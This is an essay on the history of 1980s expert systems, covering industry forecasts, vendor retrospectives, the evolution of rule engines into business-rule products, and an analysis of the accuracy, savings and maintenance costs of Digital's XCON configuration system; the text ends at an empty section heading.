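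Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert-system tools but steady government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University forecast an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. Of the panellists, he came closest to a technical criticism, complaining that people saw a few working programs and assumed that thirty thousand rules would do what a few hundred had not. He said that analysing a body of knowledge was hard, that some people could not do it, and that AI would be blamed for their failures.

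When an audience member asked for examples of expert systems, other than XCON, that had gone into successful operation in the previous five years, John McDermott listed several. He had not been directly involved with most of them and could say only that users reportedly valued them. Boosters had been promising that the technology would transform the economy, but one of its leading builders could not vouch for a second example outside Digital Equipment.

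Haigh overstates the damage in writing that by the end of the decade the worst case was taking place just as described. DARPA did abandon its vehicle and stop new AI spending under Strategic Computing within four years of the panel, so Ohlander's forecast was also wrong. But Haigh reports in the same column that DARPA's speech recognition work had gone well and that the vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon laid a foundation for later developments. Japan ran the Fifth Generation for its planned ten years. Most of the Lisp companies failed, though the tool vendor Inference survived by moving into software for managing customer relations.

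Some funding also survived. Brian McCune, who built AI systems for the military, recalled that defence officials considered ending all AI funding in 1989 but continued it because of what a single logistics program had saved. He was speaking at a May 2018 meeting of industry pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018). The prediction about names was the most accurate. Researchers continued to work on neural networks under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. At the panel, a manager from a Fortune 50 company had said that its four-person group was already dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down.

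John McDermott's prediction was more accurate than the bankruptcies suggest. Microcomputer tools sold well in 1987, so customers were probably scaling down rather than abandoning expert systems.

### The Rise of the Expert Company

In 1988, after *New Scientist* had declared the bubble burst, Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had previously written about future machines, but this book covered systems already in use. It described more than twenty companies that had gained enormously in productivity and profit. A Los Angeles Times reviewer (1988) was left with "little doubt" that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked.

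Specialists were more critical. In 1989 a Cambridge University Press journal printed four reviews of the book together under the title *Book Reviews*. Rod Cuff, of IBM's scientific centre in Winchester, enjoyed the case histories but called the book a "distinctly unbalanced tale" because it contained no failures. Feigenbaum had reportedly told a British newspaper that the authors wanted some negative stories but could find none. Cuff thought it more likely that companies preferred to look good and that the authors had mostly interviewed people whose projects had succeeded. He added that some prototypes at IBM had not found a use, and that saying so did the company no harm.

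Geoffrey Trimble, a civil engineer at Loughborough, found the book "disappointing stuff". He wrote that for every system that dealt with a real problem there were many that were at best demonstrators, and that he had been tempted to write "50" instead of "many". He complained that the book did not explain why some systems progressed from demonstration to practical use while most did not, or say whether a programmer could have written the successful ones as ordinary algorithms.

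The chemical company Du Pont was among the book's best cases, and the reviews quote enough figures for a rough check. A Du Pont executive reported that seventy systems were in routine use and had returned seven times their cost. By the executive's account, a typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year, so seventy would save $7 million a year. Peter Hammond of Birmingham University, reviewing the same book, reports more than 200 systems and a return of about $10 million over four years. These figures are consistent if most of the systems were new, but then the record was too short to show what they would be worth once their rules needed updating. If most were not new, the typical saving was smaller than the executive believed.

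The fourth reviewer, Peter Russo of Boeing Computer Services, thought every corporate executive in America should read the book. He suggested that enthusiasts inside a company use the book's list of cases to warn the board that competitors already had these gains and that the time to catch up was running out. Feigenbaum had made the same appeal to Congress and the public about Japan.

None of the reviewers claimed that the book's success stories were invented. The book showed that expert systems sometimes brought large returns, but not how often, which a manager needed to know before starting a project. It therefore supports the oversold view both as evidence that some programs worked and as an example of how the technology was sold.

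### Reasoning without answers

At the 2018 meeting, former vendors described what they thought had gone wrong commercially. Brad Allen of Inference said that federal money had given the first companies a badly distorted picture of their market. Within a month of shipping its tool, ART, Inference was taking in a million dollars a month. Allen called this an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters, who finished exploring and then decided that the software was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves.

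Vendors could not take the new government spending as proof of demand either, because it was partly a budget tactic. Feigenbaum told the meeting that DARPA had used the Japanese project as an excuse to get more money, some of it for an AI programme that dated from the 1960s.

Corporate research departments were the other early customers, but they did not run their companies' computers. Feigenbaum tried to move IntelliCorp's software from research into daily operation at the oil company Shell. The computer manager there replied that getting approval for the last addition had been hard enough, and now Feigenbaum wanted to put Lisp on the machine. Such managers had to answer for it if a system went down, and a failure could cost the company a fortune in a day.

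The products made matters worse. Doug Lenat, who sat on Inference's advisory board, loved ART's advanced features but said that the first thing customers did was turn them off. Peter Friedland recalled people buying IntelliCorp's tool "like chocolate candy bars", though it took great skill to use well. He contrasted the one-month training course that vendors offered with the practice at the business-software company SAP, whose customers might spend three or four times the price of the software to have experts install it.

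The same firms could do well when they built the whole application. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a system for GMAC, the financing arm of General Motors, which lent car dealers the money to stock their showrooms. GMAC had two specialists who could read a dealer's books for signs of fraud or mismanagement, and they could not keep up. Shortly before the trial version was ready, one bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. The team ran the program on that dealer's earlier accounts, and it detected the trouble about a year ahead. Brown estimated that the project had earned back twice its cost eight months before it went into service. The test covered one dealer, chosen after it had gone bankrupt, and Brown did not say how many sound dealers the program would also have flagged. Building the system also required people with Stanford master's degrees in AI.

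Feigenbaum admitted, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." By his own principle, "in the knowledge lies the power", the vendors of empty shells had been selling the less valuable half of an expert system. McCune said that customers buy solutions and want to recoup their investment within a year.

### Insiders' warnings and a verdict from Fujitsu

Many people in the field knew at the time that promoters' claims were heavily inflated. Besides the Austin panel, the Butler Cox consultants Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) also urged caution, calling expert systems a technique in a primitive state and telling clients that they "will not revolutionise data processing during the next five years". In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues set out to contrast the expectations with what real projects had achieved.

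They also weaken the idea that buyers were simply misled. Large companies could get sober advice from 1983 onwards, and the Fortune 50 manager in Austin was plainly following some when telling Schank that the group would pick modest applications and not "try for a home run". Overselling can explain why so many companies in Butler Cox's 1987 survey had begun projects, but there must be another reason so few had finished, unless they only needed more time.

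The witnesses also had an interest in this explanation, since the founder of an expert-systems company would find it easier to accept that the company had sold its product badly than that few people needed it. Paul Harmon, who covered the industry in a newsletter, told the 2018 meeting that demand had never existed on the scale the companies required, and that thirty years later it still had not appeared. He added that firms selling tools for personal computers and mainframes were not run by academics, but their market faded at about the same time. When the moderator put this to the room, Friedland rejected it, and Lenat said, "I don't think anybody here is going to agree." Those who disagreed with Harmon had sold the products, while he had followed the industry as an analyst. A few insiders have been more self-critical. *AI memories*, a post on the blog Software Memories by someone closely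 involved with AI vendors in the 1980s, says the business got undue attention, "including from me".

Reid Smith of Schlumberger is a better witness than most because Smith saw the tools as a customer. Smith agreed that companies wanted particular problems solved, but explained this by saying that most of the work lay in getting knowledge into the system, and the tools on sale did not help much with that. Senator objected to shells for the same reason, which is technical rather than commercial.

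Fujitsu had the same difficulty. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of its laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, what message to take home from Japan about the company's experience with expert systems. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." This was a complaint about the method, and better advertising would not have resolved it.

Fujitsu did not give up, however. In 1994, Stanford University News Service reported on a panel led by Feigenbaum, which found that Fujitsu and Hitachi had embraced expert systems and could offer other companies both the software and technical help using it. The large American computer makers offered little software and almost no support. Both reports come through Feigenbaum, but they are compatible. Acquiring the knowledge was hard everywhere, but Japanese customers could get help from the computer maker's own engineers, while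 many American buyers had only a shell and a month's training.

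## The view that expert systems succeeded and became ordinary software

Some of the people who built and sold expert systems deny that the technology declined. They argue that companies kept writing rules after the vendors folded, under other names and inside other products, until the technique was too ordinary to mention. Reid Smith of Schlumberger, who served for thirty years on the programme committee of a conference on deployed AI applications, made this argument at the 2018 meeting held by the Computer History Museum. Smith said that authors gave expert systems less and less space because "everybody does it", just as they did not mention whether they had used Fortran.

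A saying in the field makes the same point. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, reports that participants stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded. Phillips took the remark as a sign of how far the failures outnumbered the successes. The saying is hard to test because a believer can use it to credit AI with any program that works. People also had other reasons to change the name. Feigenbaum's laboratory adopted "knowledge-based systems" during the boom, and the Fortune 50 manager at the 1984 panel had dropped "expert systems" to keep expectations down. A name can disappear because the technique is everywhere or because the name has become embarrassing, so the argument has to rest on what the software contains.

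### Rules inside everyday products

Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that the work on rules had been "very strongly absorbed into the infrastructure of IT". Some eight or ten years earlier, a Google search for "business rules" had returned 180,000 results, and more recently he had noticed a $49 app called Divorce Lawyer. During the discussion, Peter Friedland searched an app store and stopped counting at 400 programs labelled as assistants, including one for an airline's website and another for players of a tank game. This evidence is thin because search results count web pages, and an app can call itself an assistant without containing any rules. Feigenbaum also conceded that business rules lacked an expert system's full knowledge base or inference engine.

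Feigenbaum told a story about some staff from Oracle, the database company, who attended an all-day tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. At the afternoon coffee break they asked, "Oh, is that all you guys have?" and explained that Oracle could put the technique inside its own system without help from the expert-system companies. Feigenbaum guessed that "they probably did."

Oracle eventually offered a rules language. The first copyright date in its manual, Van Raalte's *Oracle Business Rules Language Reference* (2006), is 2005, about twenty years after the tutorial. Oracle may have used rules earlier, but that date does not connect them with Feigenbaum's class. In October 2008 Oracle announced that it would buy RuleBurst, the parent of the rules company Haley. Washington Technology's *Oracle to buy RuleBurst* (2008) reported that Haley's software translated legislation and policies into rules,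 and InformationWeek's *Will Latest Acquisition Help Oracle Play Bigger Role* reported that Oracle meant to use it to decide who was eligible for social benefits. The staff at the tutorial were therefore right that a database company could supply its own inference engine, but even after Oracle had one, it sought a better way to enter the rules.

Far more people have used tax software than anything else on Feigenbaum's list. He told the Computer History Museum that when *The Rise of the Expert Company* came out in 1988, TurboTax was the most widely distributed expert system ever, with millions of copies. He had not kept track of how it worked since then, but guessed that it was still "the same old rule-based system". Paul Harmon, who had interviewed TurboTax's author, agreed that it had been sold as an expert system and thought it was probably full of flaws.

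Tax is an unusually good subject for rules. American tax law and forms change every year, as smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 80* points out in its account of a 1987 television programme on the subject, so the makers of tax programs must constantly update them. A company that runs its own expert system has to pay for such updates, while the maker of a tax program can sell them as a new edition. The maker also gets the changes from the government in writing, so it does not have to interview anyone.

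Some expert systems gave way to software that contained no expert's rules. Brad Allen observed that engineers would now treat several of the old applications as search problems. Verity, one of the first companies in corporate search, grew out of Brian McCune's work at the military contractor Advanced Decision Systems. Customers had to develop their own knowledge bases to use the knowledge-based part of Verity's product, and McCune recalled that they refused and wanted only the search engine.

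### How expert-system tools became business-rule engines

According to Harmon, the vendors of the remaining tools spent the 1990s unsure what to do next, until they or their new owners settled on business rules. Their customers were mostly financial companies and government bodies whose procedures were already written in manuals. Business rules were the subject of large conferences around 2008 to 2010, and makers of process software, which companies use to lay out their work as flowcharts, bought most of the vendors.

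Neuron Data fits this description best. In the mid-1980s it produced Nexpert, a shell for the Macintosh. Nexpert was written in C, a conventional language, and customers could call it from their own programs. By 1999, Phillips found, Neuron Data was selling "business rules solutions" for websites and automated telephone lines. Its co-founder Alain Rappaport told the Computer History Museum that the company went public in March 2000, that the German company Brokat bought it, and that Brokat sold the technology to Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company.

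The records confirm this but show one more owner in between. Accounts filed by Blaze Software (2001), as the company was by then called, date Brokat's purchase to 29 September 2000. According to Lookup Mainframe Software's catalogue entry *Blaze Advisor* (2013), HNC Software acquired the product in 2001. HNC had started out selling neural networks. Fair Isaac took over HNC in a merger completed in August 2002, as PropertyCasualty360's *Fair, Isaac Completes HNC Merger* (2002) reported.

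By 2005 Fair Isaac had built the engine, now called Blaze Advisor, into its products for detecting fraud and making credit decisions. ADTmag's *Fair Isaac Snags RulesPower to Boost Rules Capability* (2005) reports that the company bought RulesPower, a smaller firm, that year and acquired its tools for tracing dependencies between rules and finding conflicts and gaps. The Stanford group had run into such conflicts and gaps with MYCIN in the 1970s. Businesses that adopted the engine had the same maintenance problem, and Fair Isaac considered it worth paying to contain.

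Harmon said that all the business-rule vendors were old expert-system vendors, but few of the old vendors in Phillips's thesis took that road:

- Inference split in 1995. The part that made software for call centres went public under the old name, while the expert-system tool ART went to a new firm, Brightware, which turned to software for answering customers' email and kept ART on sale.
- Aion, which sold a mainframe tool, merged in 1992 with a competitor, AICorp, to form Trinzic. Platinum Technology, a data-warehousing company, absorbed Trinzic in 1995.
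- IntelliCorp moved into software for planning a company's operations, and Carnegie Group, another of the early vendors, into software for managing customers. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998.

CLIPS, one of the more lasting offshoots, came from a customer. NASA needed ART to run on ordinary computers, so it wrote CLIPS as a clone and licensed it cheaply. Phillips called CLIPS widespread in 1999.

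The largest software companies bought rule engines. IBM agreed to pay 215 million euros, or $340 million, for ILOG, a French company that the IT History Society dates to 1987. PropertyCasualty360's *IBM Completes Acquisition of ILOG* (2009) quotes an IBM manager on adding ILOG's rules product to IBM's process-management software, as one would expect from Harmon's account. IBM later renamed the product Operational Decision Manager. When Paul Haley told a mailing list that RuleBurst was buying the company he had founded, he noted that it was the second sale of a rules vendor in thirty days.

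The documentation for some of these products acknowledges their descent from expert systems. Red Hat's *JBoss Rules 5 Reference Guide* explains to business programmers what an inference engine is and names MYCIN as the most famous expert system. The engine also performs truth maintenance, which means withdrawing a conclusion when the facts behind it change. Doug Lenat had listed this among the features that ART's customers switched off. A related JBoss manual credits AI research on knowledge representation with most of the theory behind the product. JBoss Rules therefore inherited much more than a few if-then statements. Oracle still sells a rule language, documented in its *Rules Language Reference* for version 14.1.2 of its process software, and promotes its engine as a way for business analysts to change policies without programming.

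### Written procedures and expert judgement

Harmon does not think this history vindicates expert systems. People who write business rules copy what "had already been stated in a rulebook", which is much easier than interviewing a specialist. Harmon concluded that there had been a market for parts of the technology, which did not fit the big model its makers had in mind.

Examples from vendors and engineers support Harmon. CRN's *IBM To Acquire Business Rules Software Developer ILOG* describes rules that give a company's best customers priority in a telephone queue. *A Business Rule Perspective on a Standard Rule Language* (2004) includes a rule that changes a customer's status after $500 of spending in a month, and proposes that sales, billing and delivery systems from different suppliers should share such rules. These rules are correct because the company has decided on them, whereas MYCIN's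 rule about *Pseudomonas* could be wrong about the patient. Since managers can simply announce the rules, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck hardly arises, and the Dreyfuses' argument about what experts cannot say does not apply. A practitioner's article for BPMInstitute.org, *Business Rules*, says that early expert systems had "no concept of representing corporate rules" and were meant to emulate a person's decisions.

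Encoding written procedures took a lot of work and did not guarantee good conduct. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on rules, and remarked that this had not done the bank much good.

The objection seems right about most of what companies now call business rules. The inference engine survived, nearly whole in products such as Red Hat's, but its owners stopped claiming that it held expertise. Defenders can reply that the line between written rules and expert knowledge moves, since a profession may later write down what only its specialists know today. They can also look for exceptions, which would be deployed systems whose rules hold judgement that appears in no rulebook.

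### Systems that held an expert's judgement

PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests, is a good candidate for an expert system that became ordinary software, because its first 55 rules were in no textbook. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that the lung specialist gave the rules to the hospital, which licensed them in 1979 to the company that sold most of the testing machines. In 1996 Feigenbaum, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, went to a Pentagon clinic with severe breathing trouble. After the test he watched the printer and recognised PUFF's report. The doctor told him that it was artificial intelligence, so at least one user still used that term for a working program.

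The identification depends on Feigenbaum's memory. He recalled about 400 rules, many more than in his 1977 paper, though the program may have grown since. If he was right, PUFF's rules stayed in use for at least seventeen years.

Lung specialists have since written much of this judgement down. *Application of Machine Learning in Pulmonary Function Assessment* describes current interpretation as "rules based", with published guidelines. *New software for assessment and interpretation of pulmonary function tests in adults*, a 2026 validation study, explains that readers compare measurements with reference values and then follow algorithms set by American and European medical societies. Someone writing PUFF today could start from published guidelines, and Harmon would presumably class the result with business rules. But both papers report that doctors still differ considerably in how they read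 the same tests, so the guidelines have not fully replaced specialists' own judgement.

The diagnostic program DXplain is another candidate, and Smith co-wrote a survey of thirty years of applications that contains others. Among commercial products, Syntelligence's systems came close. They assessed the risk of lending to or insuring medium-sized companies. The company encoded the judgement of senior underwriters as functions that were more like spreadsheet formulas than if-then rules. Peter Hart, a co-founder, said that interviews had worked well and that customers' best experts later added to the systems' knowledge themselves. Thousands of credit officers and underwriters used the systems.

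The company closed in early 1991, after a recession stopped banks and insurers from buying. Its largest customer, a British insurer, bought the assets, hired many of the technical staff and kept the system running for quite a few years, according to Hart. The only later use he knew of was a copy revived for a patent case. Hart also explained that the market was limited because insurers with enough cases can use simple methods and don't need an underwriter's judgement. The head of the insurer Allstate had once told him that after 40 million drivers "you've pretty much seen them all".

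Self-driving cars revived demand for rule writers for a time. Feigenbaum told the meeting that the head of Mobileye, which makes cameras for such cars, thought safe driving required more than recognising objects. Feigenbaum said the company had 600 people writing rules and planned to have 1,000. If the figure is right, it suggests the method still needed a lot of labour for tasks outside a narrow field.

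Feigenbaum named a program that painted pictures as the longest-lived expert system. The artist Harold Cohen began it in 1973 and, by Feigenbaum's account, eventually gave it 15,000 rules drawn from his own knowledge. Museums and galleries around the world exhibited its pictures. Cohen was both the specialist and the knowledge engineer, and he could refine the rules for more than forty years before he died in 2016.

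## What Digital Equipment's configuration system saved and what it cost

Both defenders and critics of expert systems cite XCON, the program Digital Equipment used to configure its computers. Defenders point to savings of $25 million or $40 million a year, and critics point to how many people Digital needed to keep the rules up to date. These figures come from different years and may not describe the same set of programs.

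### Turning an order into a computer

Most computer makers sold a few standard systems, but Digital let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of its machines were one of a kind and someone had to configure each one separately. John McDermott's *The Formative Years*, a 1981 history of the project, explains that technical editors did this at the plants where Digital assembled and tested its systems. They checked each customer's order and drew diagrams for the technicians who built the machine. About one order in five lacked a part that another part required.

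*R1* (McDermott, 1980) estimated how much a configurer had to know. Digital supported about 420 components for its VAX-11/780 computer, and a configurer needed roughly eight facts about each, or more than 3,300 in total. The configurer also had to know the constraints on how the parts fitted together, many of which nobody had written down.

The controllers for disk drives and terminals show how an order could go wrong. They came on circuit boards that plugged into a backplane, a row of slots mounted in a box, which went into a cabinet. Each board needed slots with the right pins, and all the boards in a backplane shared one power regulator, which had a limit. Terminal controllers also needed space for their sockets on a panel in the same cabinet. Some departures from the best sequence of boards impaired the machine. If the last board did not fit, the editor had to add another box, and perhaps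 another cabinet to hold it. Editors tended to assume an order was sound until they ran into a problem, and might then have to undo earlier work.

### One rule and its exception

McDermott called his program R1, and Digital renamed it XCON. It worked forward from the order in six stages. First it checked for gross errors, such as parts that ran on different voltages. Then it filled the main cabinet, filled the boxes that held the boards, placed the panels, laid the machine out on the floor and chose the cables. Each rule belonged to one small task within a stage, and the program left a task when none of that task's rules still applied.

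One of the rules for power supplies runs roughly as follows:

- IF the current task is to assign power supplies, AND a module already sits at a recorded position in a cabinet, AND the cabinet has room for a supply to serve that position, AND the order has no unused supply, AND the program has the order's voltage and frequency, THEN look up a matching supply in the parts database and add it to the order.

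Once that rule has added a supply, a second rule can install it. One kind of module, an adaptor, also needs a particular voltage regulator, so a third rule can install the supply and the regulator together. When the module is an adaptor and the regulator is available, both the second and third rules apply. The interpreter, McDermott's name for the inference engine, then chooses the rule that matches more of the facts, on the assumption that it covers a special case.

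R1's rules needed no confidence numbers like MYCIN's, because a power supply either fits or does not. The program also rarely had to undo a step. On 20 sample orders averaging 88 components, it took about 1,050 steps and two and a half minutes of computer time per order. Fitting boards into boxes was the only stage where it sometimes had to try several arrangements, and its first attempt succeeded on 18 of the 20 orders. McDermott thought this depended on the structure of the task, because a configurer who considers enough facts at each step can place the parts in an order that never spoils an earlier choice.

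McDermott started from two manuals and a Digital engineer's breakdown of the job, then showed experts R1's configurations and asked what was wrong with them. A single mistake usually brought out several rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. A version with about 250 rules could configure simple orders correctly, and handling special situations took about 500 more. The experts swore that they had told him everything relevant to two of the subtasks, so he wrote those as ordinary Lisp routines, but the experts had left things out and the routines later had to be rewritten as rules. This is mixed evidence on whether specialists can state what they know. Digital's experts could, but only when a mistake prompted them, and they were poor judges of when they had finished. They were also describing a machine that their own company had designed, which is easier to put into words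 than a doctor's impression of a patient.

### How often it was right

In October and November 1979 Digital tested R1 on the 50 orders it had booked most recently, so nobody could pick easy ones. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes. Even if each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 76 per cent of the orders right, just above the 75 per cent McDermott had promised. But ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those technical editors worked out. Counting only the other two, R1 got at least 96 per cent right. The test slightly overstated R1's accuracy, because Digital and McDermott corrected the program after each batch of ten orders.

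In regular use the results were worse. From May to December 1980 the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders, though people at Digital had expected R1 to configure at least 90 per cent correctly. A Digital engineer sorted the reports into five classes of about equal size: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, typing errors in the order, and groundless complaints. Assuming one report per order, R1's rules were at fault in about 16 per cent of orders, and its rules or data in about 24 per cent. That leaves 76 per cent of orders with neither fault, the same figure as the stricter reading of the test.

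McDermott put this down to inexperience, since the program had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders. The later record supports him. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual textbook figures of 80,000 orders by 1986 and 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. If Digital was still counting problem reports, the plants complained about 2 to 5 per cent of orders. That rate would not include configurations that worked but cost more than they should have. It also needs to be compared with the technical editors' own error rate, which none of these accounts gives.

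R1's correct configurations were not always useful to the plants. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders. Completing orders was one of the main reasons for building the program, but the plants assembled what they could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. McDermott and two colleagues changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the extra parts and once without. The change took less than a month's work and about 50 rules.

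McDermott also worried about what Digital expected. He suspected that some of R1's supporters thought of it as a program, which programmers can finish, when it was more like an expert, who is never finished and keeps making occasional mistakes.

### From 250 rules to 10,000

The number of rules grew fortyfold in ten years. McDermott gives the counts up to 1980. The later counts come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), by Virginia Barker, Dennis O'Connor and colleagues.

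| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration version, for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all Digital's American assembly plants |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |
| 1989 | 10,129 | XCON alone, without its sister systems |

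Bobrow and colleagues reported 3,500 rules in 1986, but that was probably an older count, since the system is unlikely to have almost doubled in a year.

R1 gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 of them supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The others let it configure incomplete orders twice, follow special instructions for customers who bought many similar machines, and plan a floor layout for a particular room. Digital also kept extending the program to more systems, and by November 1983 it could configure every Digital system that sold in significant volume, according to KubeDojo's web history *The Rule-Based Fortune*. Some of the apparent cost of upkeep was therefore the cost of making the system do more.

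McDermott had argued in 1980 that extending a rule-based program was quite easy, and for the first year or two it was. When R1 gained the ability to configure incomplete orders twice and to follow special instructions for particular customers, the existing rules needed almost no change. But the rule base had become untidy. When four people at Carnegie Mellon rewrote it that year, they found many places where one general rule could replace several, and they cut the total by a third. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected, and he predicted that it would not be the last.

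By 1987, Soloway and colleagues reported, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming steadily harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about a dozen every working day. The rule language imposed no organisation on the rules, and when rules conflicted, the interpreter preferred the more specific one. Adding a condition to one rule could therefore make it override another that had always taken precedence.

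Digital responded by starting a successor to XCON, written in a new rule language called RIME, which stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". R1's task names were labels that didn't explain what each task was for, so a new maintainer had to work out the program's method from how its rules behaved. The 1987 paper assessed how much RIME might help while Digital was still writing the new version, so it does not show whether maintenance became cheaper. The system kept growing, by nearly 4,000 rules over the next two years, which suggests at least that its size had not stopped the work.

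### The savings

*Putting Knowledge to Work*, a Time article from the later 1980s, reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Digital boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system.

The related system was probably XSEL, which McDermott's group began developing to help salespeople choose components. A salesperson would describe what the customer needed, XSEL would pick the processor, memory, software and main devices, and R1 would add the cabinets, cables and everything else. If the related system was XSEL, the $40 million covers more software than Time's $25 million, so the two figures don't conflict. But Time described XCON as helping salespeople choose parts, which was XSEL's job, so the magazine may have treated the two systems as one. In that case,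 its $25 million would also cover both, and the $40 million would just be a later or more generous estimate.

Both estimates seem to have come from Digital. Haigh attributes the larger one to the company. The smaller one is usually unattributed; the Middlesex notes state only that XCON "was reckoned" to save that much. The 1989 article puts the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year, which is consistent with either estimate. Dennis O'Connor, who co-wrote the article, became R1's principal sponsor inside Digital after the first demonstration in 1979 and sat on its steering committee. He knew the system well, but he had also argued for it for ten years.

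Descriptions of the $25 million attribute it to fewer free parts for customers whose orders had gone wrong, faster assembly, and happier customers. Digital could have counted the free parts from its own records, but it would have had to estimate the value of faster assembly, and any sum for customer satisfaction is close to a guess. Neither figure comes with a calculation or a statement of whether Digital had already subtracted the system's running costs.

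By a rough check, the claimed savings of $25 million a year are plausible, but they could be two or three times too high. If XCON processed 80,000 orders in its first six years or so, it averaged about 13,000 a year, which puts the saving at about $1,900 an order. The yearly volume must have been higher by the end, once the program covered more models, so the saving per order was lower, perhaps $1,000. A VAX-11/780 cost well over $100,000, and finding a missing cabinet before the machine left the plant could easily have saved one per cent of that on average. A $1,000 saving is harder to believe for the much cheaper computers that XCON also configured.

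Another reason to be cautious about the savings figures is that they compare XCON with technical editors doing the same job by hand. Digital had the job only because it sold so many options, and it could also have avoided many errors by selling standard systems, as its competitors did. Its managers presumably thought that offering so many options won them customers, but the savings figures don't show whether it did.

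### The cost of upkeep

Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum in 2018 that maintaining the system cost Digital $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because the products kept changing. He was illustrating the burden of upkeep, so he had little reason to understate the figure. But he was recalling another organisation's costs thirty years later, and he did not say which staff or machines the figure covered.

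The other common figure is from Haigh, who reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. That count covers more than XCON, and possibly more than XCON and XSEL. Dividing Feigenbaum's $2.7 million by 59 gives about $46,000 a person, which seems too little for a skilled programmer with an office and a computer, even then. His figure therefore probably covers XCON alone or an earlier, smaller team. At an assumed $100,000 a person, it would pay for 27 people, a believable number between the 12 whom Digital assigned to R1 in 1980 and the 59 of 1989.

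Only five of the original 12 staff maintained and extended the program. Three kept the parts database up to date, three worked on how other departments would use the system, and one was the manager. Digital would have needed some of this work for a conventional program too, and it would have had to teach human configurers about each new product. The extra cost of the expert system was therefore less than the whole cost of its staff.

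The table divides the yearly savings by the yearly upkeep. It uses Digital's two estimates of the savings and a quarter of each, in case the company overstated them fourfold. The right-hand column counts all 59 staff at the assumed $100,000 each.

| Savings a year | Upkeep of $2.7 million | Upkeep of $5.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| $25 million | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| $10 million | 3.7 | 1.7 |
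| $6.25 million | 2.3 | 1.1 |

XCON pays for itself in every case, though barely in the last. That case compares a quarter of the lower savings estimate with the cost of staff for all of Digital's expert systems, which is probably unfair to XCON. It makes more sense to compare the cost of the 59 staff with the $40 million, since both figures cover more than one system. If staff cost $150,000 each, the last case would become a loss, and a quarter of the $40 million would be only 1.1 times upkeep.

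The table omits some costs. Digital also paid for part of Carnegie Mellon's work and, unless the staff figures already include it, for the rewrite in RIME. Engineers outside the group gave their time as experts. The computers cost less than one might expect, since an average order in late 1980 took 15 minutes on a VAX-11/780, and at that rate 80,000 orders would have kept one machine busy for a little over two years.

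None of these omissions looks large enough to overturn the result. On Feigenbaum's figure, Digital would have had to overstate the $25 million about ninefold before XCON lost money. That the system worked and was profitable is about as well supported as anything in the history of the boom. XCON is also evidence against the claim that rules could never work on a large scale, since it had passed 10,000 of them and was still running. The weaker claim, that large rule bases are expensive and awkward to maintain, does hold for XCON, according to the people who maintained it.

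### Why few companies could copy it

Upkeep of $2.7 million, spread over 13,000 orders a year, comes to about $200 an order. A manufacturer with 500 complicated orders a year would need to spend $5,400 on each to support the same staff. The real difference would be smaller, because a smaller product range needs fewer rules, but high volume was still a large advantage. Digital had to solve the same problem thousands of times a year, and each mistake was expensive.

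R1 was also lucky to start with the VAX, which was complicated enough to interest researchers but simple enough for existing methods to handle. Digital's most serious configuration problem in 1978 was the PDP-11, an older line of computers with more than ten times as many components and less clear-cut constraints. McDermott and his colleagues nearly began with the PDP-11, and he later thought that if they had, Digital would never have adopted R1.

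Digital did not pay for the first version. The manager in charge of the problem wanted to believe that the program was possible but would not fund it. Carnegie Mellon's computer science department supported speculative work of this kind, so McDermott built the prototype there in about three months. A company without such a partner had to buy a shell and find a knowledge engineer, or pay for a prototype before anyone knew whether it would work.

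People inside the company also protected the project. McDermott wrote that R1 survived because it had a few strong supporters and made no enemies, and he credited three of its spokesmen with keeping expectations low. Vendors did nearly the opposite when they promoted expert systems to everyone else, often using XCON as the example.

Staffing was the other obstacle. The five people who took over R1's rules each needed about three months to become proficient in the language, and only one of them is known to have had a strong background in AI. Ordinary programmers could therefore learn the skills, but Digital had Carnegie Mellon's help while its staff learned, and the researchers did almost all the development for the first two years. Haigh argues that few companies could sustain a group like Digital's because a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

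XCON may be a poor guide to how much upkeep other expert systems needed, because half of its rules changed every year as Digital brought out new products. At the 2018 meeting, Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp agreed with Feigenbaum that most knowledge bases went out of date quickly, but made an exception for systems meant to preserve what one irreplaceable employee knew. His example was a sergeant at Travis Air Force Base who retired after 40 years of scheduling cargo planes. The base immediately hired him back as a consultant for much more money. A system that preserved such a person's knowledge might need little maintenance, but it would handle far fewer cases than XCON, and its owner would have to record the knowledge before the expert left.

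### What became of XCON

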